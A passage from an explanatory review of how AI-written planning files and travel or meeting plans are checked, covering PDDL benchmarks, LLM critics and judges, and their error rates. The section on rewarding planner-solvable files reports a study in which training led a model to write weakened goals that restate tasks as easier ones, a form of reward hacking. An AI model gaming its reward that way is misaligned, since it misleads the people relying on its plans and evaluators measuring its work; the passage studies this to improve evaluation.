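| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | 64.9% → 77.2% | 96.5% | 84.2% → 84.2% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | 40.0% → 41.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% → 56.7% |
| PDDL 2.1 | 35.0% → 50.0% | 55.0% | 0% → 0% |

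On Planetarium, the share of files that passed every check rose twice as much as the share that matched the reference. On PDDL 2.1, half the files eventually passed every check, but none matched the reference. In the other AutoPlanBench domains, repair reduced the number of matching files from 40 to 34 out of 60, so the LLM must have changed at least six files that already matched.

In one PDDL 2.1 problem, a planetary rover had to take a soil sample, send the data to its lander, and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's file had the right goal but no metric, so any plan that delivered the data was valid for that file, however often the rover recharged. The planner, VAL and the critic all accepted the result.

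### How well LLMs detect errors in PDDL

The planner and VAL never see the description, so only the critic could have noticed the missing metric. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, all from the GPT-4.1-mini tests:

| Critic's verdict | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 of 24 cases. Two-thirds of the files it rejected were faithful, compared with three-quarters of those it accepted, so its verdict barely distinguished faithful files from unfaithful ones in this small sample. In one case it objected that a crate could not be clear while resting on another crate. "Clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate, so the file was right. Objections like this may explain why repair damaged good files.

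Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Text2World*, a benchmark for writing domain files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote domain files, and people and an LLM independently checked the actions for errors. The LLM's verdicts were 55.0% accurate, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and it found 45.0% of the faulty files. The published rates imply that about half the files were faulty and that the LLM also flagged about 35% of the sound ones.

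Neither result is much evidence about current models. The critics in the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 tests rejected very few files, and most of the files they reviewed were probably faithful, at least on Planetarium. But nobody has published a manual check of the critics' verdicts. On Planetarium without an example, the pipeline accepted all 59 of GPT-5.5's completed files, including four that were not equivalent to the reference.

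Someone who knows PDDL can check the goal directly. Even in the Blocksworld, Gripper and Floor Tile problems, which had the longest goals, the reference goal averaged fewer than five facts. The starting state is longer and more tedious to check, but an omission there is more likely to stop the planner.

### Rewarding an LLM for files that a planner can solve

A planner can grade millions of files without human help, so its results are an attractive training signal. But an LLM trained on them may learn to write easier tasks. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (August 2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues measured both the benefit and the risk. Without using reference files, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to write both the domain file and the problem file for four sets of PlanBench tasks.

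For the evaluation, they counted an output as faithful if the planner solved it and it passed three checks against the reference:

- **Goal:** its conditions mean the same as the reference goal, after allowing for different names.
- **Objects:** it has the right objects, with the right types.
- **Actions:** the preconditions and effects match, and the plan still works under the reference's actions.

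The last column below gives the share of solved files that failed these checks:

| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Solved files that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Prompting, with planner errors as feedback | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Training on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full training method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

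Training on planner success raised the share of solved tasks by five percentage points over prompting alone, but slightly lowered the share solved faithfully. The share of tasks with unfaithful files that the planner could solve rose from 7.7% to 14.2%. The most common fault, found in 38.4% of these files, was a weakened goal, like the missing `(on b c)`.

This is good evidence that the reward encouraged easier restatements, but the two models differed in more than training. The prompted model had PDDL examples and fixed assumptions about the domain, while the trained model had to learn without them. A better comparison would test the same model with the same prompt before and after training.

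The full method gives the model three roles. The *actor* writes the files, the *judge* predicts whether the planner will solve them, and the *editor* repairs them if it doesn't. The actor's reward is

$$R = b + 0.3\,s$$

where $b$ is 1 if the planner solves the actor's first version and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1.

It is unclear why this makes the files more faithful. The judge learns only from the planner's verdicts, so a perfect judge would give the highest score to a file that restated the task as an easier one. But the judge gave an average of 0.76 to faithful files and 0.48 to unfaithful ones that the planner had solved, perhaps because the unfaithful files looked more like the failures it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing most of the model's parameters between the roles leaves less room for shortcuts, but their proof relies on assumptions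 about training that the experiments don't test.

The paper's figures also conflict. In one table, the method without the judge faithfully solves 13% of tasks in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names. In another table, what appears to be the same set-up solves none. The fall to 6.4% therefore needs replication before anyone relies on this kind of training to keep files faithful.

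### When the reference rejects a reasonable file

A file that differs from the reference may still be right. It may express the same task in another way or follow a different but reasonable reading of the request.

Rosa and colleagues' results show that harmless differences are common. When the prompt contained no example, all 60 of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files were equivalent to the reference, but the stricter comparison rejected 14 of them. Only the stricter comparison is available for PDDL 2.1. There, the pipeline accepted 93.3% of Opus 4.7's files, and 25.0% matched the reference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.3% and 6.7%. The rover problem shows that some mismatches are real errors, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

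In the other AutoPlanBench domains, adding one solved example to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 66.7% to 98.3%. The planner solved every file with or without the example. One example can show a model which facts the reference files usually list, so many of the original mismatches were probably differences in convention. Hu and colleagues also needed a category for harmless variations when they sorted the differences between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's domain files and the references.

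A planning file is harder to score when the request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks a robot to "stack a, b and c in that order". The user could mean that a goes at the bottom of the tower or at the top. The reference contains only one of these goals, so Planetarium's check would reject a file with the other.

Benchmarks reduce this problem by generating the description and the reference together, or one from the other. That makes the reference more trustworthy, but the descriptions are more precise than most people's requests. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used goals that video game testers had written informally, and attributes some of the models' occasional failures to ambiguous language.

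Another option is to test the plan instead of comparing files. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, had LLMs write both PDDL files and used VAL to check the resulting plans against the reference files, because a task can have more than one correct formalisation. On 100 Blocksworld tasks, GPT-4o wrote solvable files for 64, and 60 of the plans were correct. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also tests whether plans can be carried out, which lets it cover more than Planetarium's three domains.

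Testing one plan can miss a fault in the planning file. If b is already on c at the start, a file whose goal omits `(on b c)` still produces the right tower, because the shortest plan only moves a. The same file would fail from a different start. A plan from the rover file without a metric would also pass, even if the rover recharged more often than necessary.

Rosa and colleagues suggest, as a future improvement, testing each file's plan against the other file. In the original three-block example, the reference's four-action plan also reaches the goal in the LLM's file, but the LLM file's two-action plan fails the reference, which shows that the LLM's file omits part of the goal. If the LLM's file instead added a requirement, its plan would pass the reference, but the reference's plan could fail the LLM's file. If the files differed only in notation, both plans would pass. With the two readings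 of "in that order", both plans would fail, and the only way to settle which reading is right is to ask the user.

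## Travel and meeting plans with unclear requirements

People who ask for a holiday plan leave most details open, whereas a request to stack blocks "in that order" leaves only one open. In *TripScore* (2025), Qu, Xiao and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 requests that users sent to Trip.com Group's planning service in one month. In 39.3%, the user gave only a destination and a length of stay. In another 38.3%, the user wrote a request in their own words, and in 22.4% they ticked detailed preferences on a list.

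Users who name only a city and a number of days still expect time for lunch and a hotel they can reach. Unlike the depot firm's limit of 50 units, these expectations are not stated in the request. A plan that ignores them is incorrect even if it satisfies every written rule.

### Common sense as a list of rules

*TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark of trips within the United States, dealt with this by writing down some of the unstated rules. Its hard constraints come from the request, such as the budget or a preferred cuisine, and its commonsense constraints cover what travellers take for granted. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a planning system tested on the benchmark, gives the examples of a reasonable route and keeping a day's activities in one city. There are five hard constraints and eight commonsense ones, according to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026). A plan passes if it meets all that apply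 and fails otherwise, so it doesn't have to match a reference plan.

A rule is common sense only if people share it. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024) reports that the evaluation includes "odd rules", which the researchers had to explain to their agents in advance.

Scores on TravelPlanner rose quickly. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that GPT-4 met all the constraints on 0.6% of requests in the original test. Adding external verifiers later raised the success rate to 20.6%, and a system that combined an LLM with algorithmic planning reached 97%. Once common sense is written as a list of rules, a program can search for a plan that obeys them. A traveller might still dislike that plan, and *TripTailor* tried to assess whether they would.

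### Generated plans against real itineraries

For TripTailor, Shen and colleagues collected nearly 4,000 well-rated itineraries for 40 Chinese cities, had an LLM write a matching request for each, and tested models on 703 of these requests. The "feasibility" test checks only that every place is in the database and that nothing essential, such as a hotel, is missing. The "rationality" test covers the budget, meal prices, the length of visits, and repeated restaurants or attractions. A plan can therefore pass the feasibility test and still be over budget. Finally, judges compare the plan with the real itinerary.

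| Method | Passed feasibility | Passed rationality | Beat the real itinerary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 22.6% | 7.5% |
| o1-mini | 78.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, planning in fixed stages | 97.3% | 63.7% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o passed 76.7% of the individual rationality checks, but a plan fails if it breaks even one, for example by including the same restaurant twice. Planning in fixed stages that imitate how people plan a trip helped the smaller model far more than it would have if the model had only lacked information about the cities.

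The last column is weaker evidence because the LLM wrote each request from the real itinerary, so that itinerary was bound to suit the request. The judges also ranked the models differently. The LLM judges rated o1-mini's itinerary above the real one in 23.2% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12.9%. With a separate judge model trained on pairs of real itineraries, the figures were 12.4% for o1-mini and 22.3% for GPT-4o. All the models date from about 2024, and newer ones may do better.

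### A weekend within budget that the travellers would reject

Suppose a retired couple who like a relaxed pace ask for a city trip from Friday evening to Sunday for at most 900. The plan they receive costs 780: 180 for trains, 300 for the hotel, 200 for meals and 100 for tickets. On Saturday they leave the hotel at 06:45, visit a viewpoint, a castle, a museum, a botanical garden and a harbour, and return at 22:15. Every place is open when they arrive, they have time to get from one to the next, and nothing is repeated. The plan fits the budget and dates and follows the usual commonsense rules.

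In *Trip+* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues publish rules for scoring such a day. The traveller's preferred pace decides which limits apply, and each rule gives 1, 0.5 or 0. Here is the couple's Saturday, scored for them and for a backpacker who likes busy days:

| Saturday | Relaxed pace | Busy pace |
|---|---|---|
| Five attractions | 0 | 1 |
| 15.5 hours from start to finish | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ends at 22:15 | 0 | 0.5 |
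| Starts at 06:45 | 0 | No rule |
| No rest break | 0 | No rule |

Moving two attractions to Sunday, starting at 09:30, resting after lunch and finishing by 19:00 would give the couple's plan full marks on all five rules without raising the cost, so the bad Saturday wasn't due to the budget. The original day is tolerable for the backpacker, so a single list of commonsense rules can't determine whether it is a good plan.

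The exact limits are debatable. Chen and colleagues say that tourism research motivated the categories but not the numbers. A couple might enjoy five attractions on the same square more than two at opposite ends of the city.

Trip+ tests models on 153 conversations with 11 kinds of traveller. The model sees the traveller's profile but not the limits used for scoring. The strongest model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.88 out of 1 on feasibility checks and 0.90 on stated requirements, but only 0.64 on the preferences in the profile. Chen and colleagues report that 99% of its "valid" plans had pace problems, such as too many activities or too little rest.

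"Valid" means only that the model was right to offer a plan instead of asking a question or reporting that no plan exists. 24% of these plans still broke a transport requirement. Only 1% had no pace problem, so unless very few plans were feasible, nearly all the feasible ones must have had a pace problem too. The count also doesn't distinguish a slightly tight connection from a day like the couple's.

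Trip+ then has four LLMs play the traveller and rate the trip from 1 to 5 for comfort, timing, cost and enjoyment. All 18 models averaged between 2.9 and 3.1. A 3 for physical comfort means "acceptable but visibly tiring". The model with the lowest feasibility score was rated slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so these ratings are of little use for comparing how well the models plan. Human reviewers found that 93% of the sampled ratings fitted the itinerary and the judge's stated reasons. Nobody took the trips, so this review could check only the judges' consistency.

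### One accepted answer in Natural Plan

Google's Natural Plan, a 2024 benchmark of trip, meeting and calendar tasks, gives the model all the timetables and calendars it needs in the prompt. It scores answers by exact match with a reference, as Qi, Zhang and colleagues note in *TREK* (2026), a travel benchmark.

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues used Natural Plan to test a system of LLM agents that write and repair PDDL files, described in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). Their models did well on calendars but badly on trips, so they inspected the tasks by hand. They found that some calendar tasks have several valid answers, although the benchmark accepts only one. Suppose Ana and Ben need an hour together on Monday:

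| Time | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–10:00 | Free | Free |
| 10:00–11:00 | Busy | Free |
| 11:00–12:00 | Free | Free |

If the reference answer is 09:00, a model that suggests 11:00 is marked wrong, although both people can attend then and neither asked for the earliest slot. The reference answer is correct, but so are others. This differs from the fault in NL4OPT, where some reference values are themselves wrong.

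The trip tasks are ambiguous in a different way, because the reference counts a travel day towards both cities. Suppose a traveller wants three days in Lisbon and then three in Porto. The reference puts them in Lisbon on days 1 to 3 and in Porto on days 3 to 5, travelling on day 3. A model that counts day 3 only towards Lisbon puts them in Porto on days 4 to 6. That plan gives the traveller what they asked for, arguably more fully, but it doesn't match the reference. If the request also said that the trip must last five days, the model could infer that the travel day counts twice, and the six-day plan would be wrong.

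According to La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only towards the city of departure, which may have a very large effect on scores. Without the agents, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on trips and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%, although they were almost level on meetings, at 85.3% and 84.4%. Given the similar meeting scores, it is more likely that Gemini inferred the benchmark's convention for counting travel days, or learned it from seeing the benchmark in training, than that it is so much better at planning trips.

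### Judging the same plans three times

Exact matching also fails when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference. La Malfa and colleagues therefore used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan corresponded to the reference. This helps with differences in wording but doesn't resolve ambiguity, because a judge that follows its instructions would still reject the 11:00 meeting.

They also had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 plans in three separate rounds. For plans that GPT-5.4 wrote directly, the gap between the highest and lowest success rates averaged 6.8 percentage points over seven tasks from Natural Plan and PlanBench. The gap was 12 points on meeting planning. If each round covered 50 plans, at least six verdicts changed between the highest and lowest rounds. More may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

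Variation this large can exceed the difference between two methods. On meeting planning, GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% with the agents and 85.3% without them. On calendar tasks the agents were ahead by 2.4 points, but the judge's verdicts on the direct answers varied by 5.2 points. Neither result shows which method is better. The agents' advantage on PlanBench's logistics tasks, 100% against 49.3%, is far too large to be explained by variation in the judge's verdicts.

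Repeating the judgement measures only consistency. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would look perfectly reliable, so someone has to compare its judgements with human ones.

### Plans that are right but differ from the reference

In most tasks in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model plans which software tools to call, and in what order, to meet a request. People labelled 720 plans as right or wrong, and five LLM judges assessed the same plans, given a reference. The judges agreed with the human labels in 75.1% to 92.2% of cases.

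As with LLM reviewers of solver code, the overall figure combines two kinds of error. The published precision and recall imply that 413 of the plans were right and 307 wrong, and that the judges erred as follows:

| Judge | Agreement | Right plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 12 (3%) | 44 (14%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.6% | 33 (8%) | 42 (14%) |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 54 (13%) | 28 (9%) |
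| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 40 (10%) | 114 (37%) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.1% | 91 (22%) | 88 (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference | 80.8% | 42 (10%) | 96 (31%) |

Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people most often, but GPT-5 accepted fewer wrong plans, so someone who wants to avoid acting on a bad plan might reasonably choose GPT-5. The last row is closest to the situation of an ordinary user, who has no reference. Without one, Gemini 3 Pro accepted more than twice as many wrong plans.

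A reference could also make a judge reject good plans just because they differ from it. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues told the judges to ask whether a plan would work, which means that it meets the goal and the constraints, uses the tools properly, and gets each result before using it.

As a judge, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 50 of the 54 plans that people had labelled correct but different from the reference (92.6%), compared with 209 of the 213 correct plans that followed it (98.1%). It may therefore be slightly biased towards plans that follow the reference, though four rejections are too few to be sure. GPT-5 accepted 52 of the 54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 51, but it was also lenient with wrong plans, so a high acceptance rate for correct plans that differ from the reference isn't enough to recommend a judge.

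### Choosing a test for everyday plans

A program is the best way to check dates, prices and opening hours because it gives the same result every time and can identify the broken rule. However, the plan must be in a format the program can process. Qi and colleagues point out that TravelPlanner uses GPT-4-Turbo to convert plans from text, so a conversion mistake can look like a planning mistake.

TREK extends program checks to unstated needs. It links each of 13 traveller types, such as elderly travellers or families with children, to facilities that the plan should include. GPT-5.6 met these needs on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but passed each of the other eight kinds of check at least 86.7% of the time.

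Qi and colleagues argue that any shortfall is the agent's fault, because every task has a human-checked reference that gets full marks. The reference proves that a plan can pass, but not that travellers want every facility on the list or that a plan without one is bad. Qi and colleagues had to discard some of their own assumptions, including that 19 pairs of traveller types were incompatible. Several of those pairings had been ruled out because of stereotypes about age or disability.

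Accepting any slot when all the participants are free would fix the calendar tasks. A program can list these slots, and a constraint check would then replace the reference answer. For the trip tasks, the benchmark could specify how to count travel days. Accepting both conventions would be worse, because a real traveller with a hotel booking usually means only one of them. Trip+ also tests whether a planner asks for clarification when a request is unclear, for example when a user says "change the restaurant" without saying which one. In the conversations built around unclear or conflicting requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview responded correctly at the ambiguous turn 77% of the time.

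No one can list all the good itineraries for a week in Japan, so human preferences are the most direct evidence of their quality. Qu and colleagues had 203 travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. All the itineraries had passed a feasibility check. Two experts judging the same pair agreed about 72% of the time, and all three agreed on 59% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, which a more careful test wouldn't remove.

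The experts still preferred some models' plans to others' when both plans were feasible, a difference that a pass rate doesn't measure. On simple requests for which GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B both produced feasible plans, the experts chose GPT-5.4's plan in 70.1% of the cases where all three agreed on a winner. That share fell to 47.7% after Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with rule-based rewards.

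LLM judges that are useful for finding broken plans can be little better than chance at picking which of two feasible plans experts prefer. When five LLMs chose between two plans, they matched the majority of experts in 54% to 60% of cases. Qu and colleagues' own formula, which combines rules with LLM ratings and weights them to fit the experts' choices, reached about 60% to 61%.

When a benchmark does rely on an LLM judge, its measured error rates allow a correction. If $p$ is the true share of right plans and $q$ the share that the judge accepts, Gemini 3 Pro's error rates with a reference give

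$$q = 0.971\,p + 0.143\,(1 - p)$$

If the judge accepts 60% of a new model's plans, the estimate for $p$ is (0.60 − 0.143) / (0.971 − 0.143), or about 55%. The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new plans, so a benchmark for travel needs its own sample of human labels.

The correction also doesn't identify which accepted plans are wrong. In Sun and colleagues' sample, about one in ten of the plans that Gemini 3 Pro accepted was wrong. If only 20% of a weaker model's plans were right, more than a third of the accepted plans would be wrong at the same error rates. Running the program checks first would keep many of the bad plans from reaching the judge.
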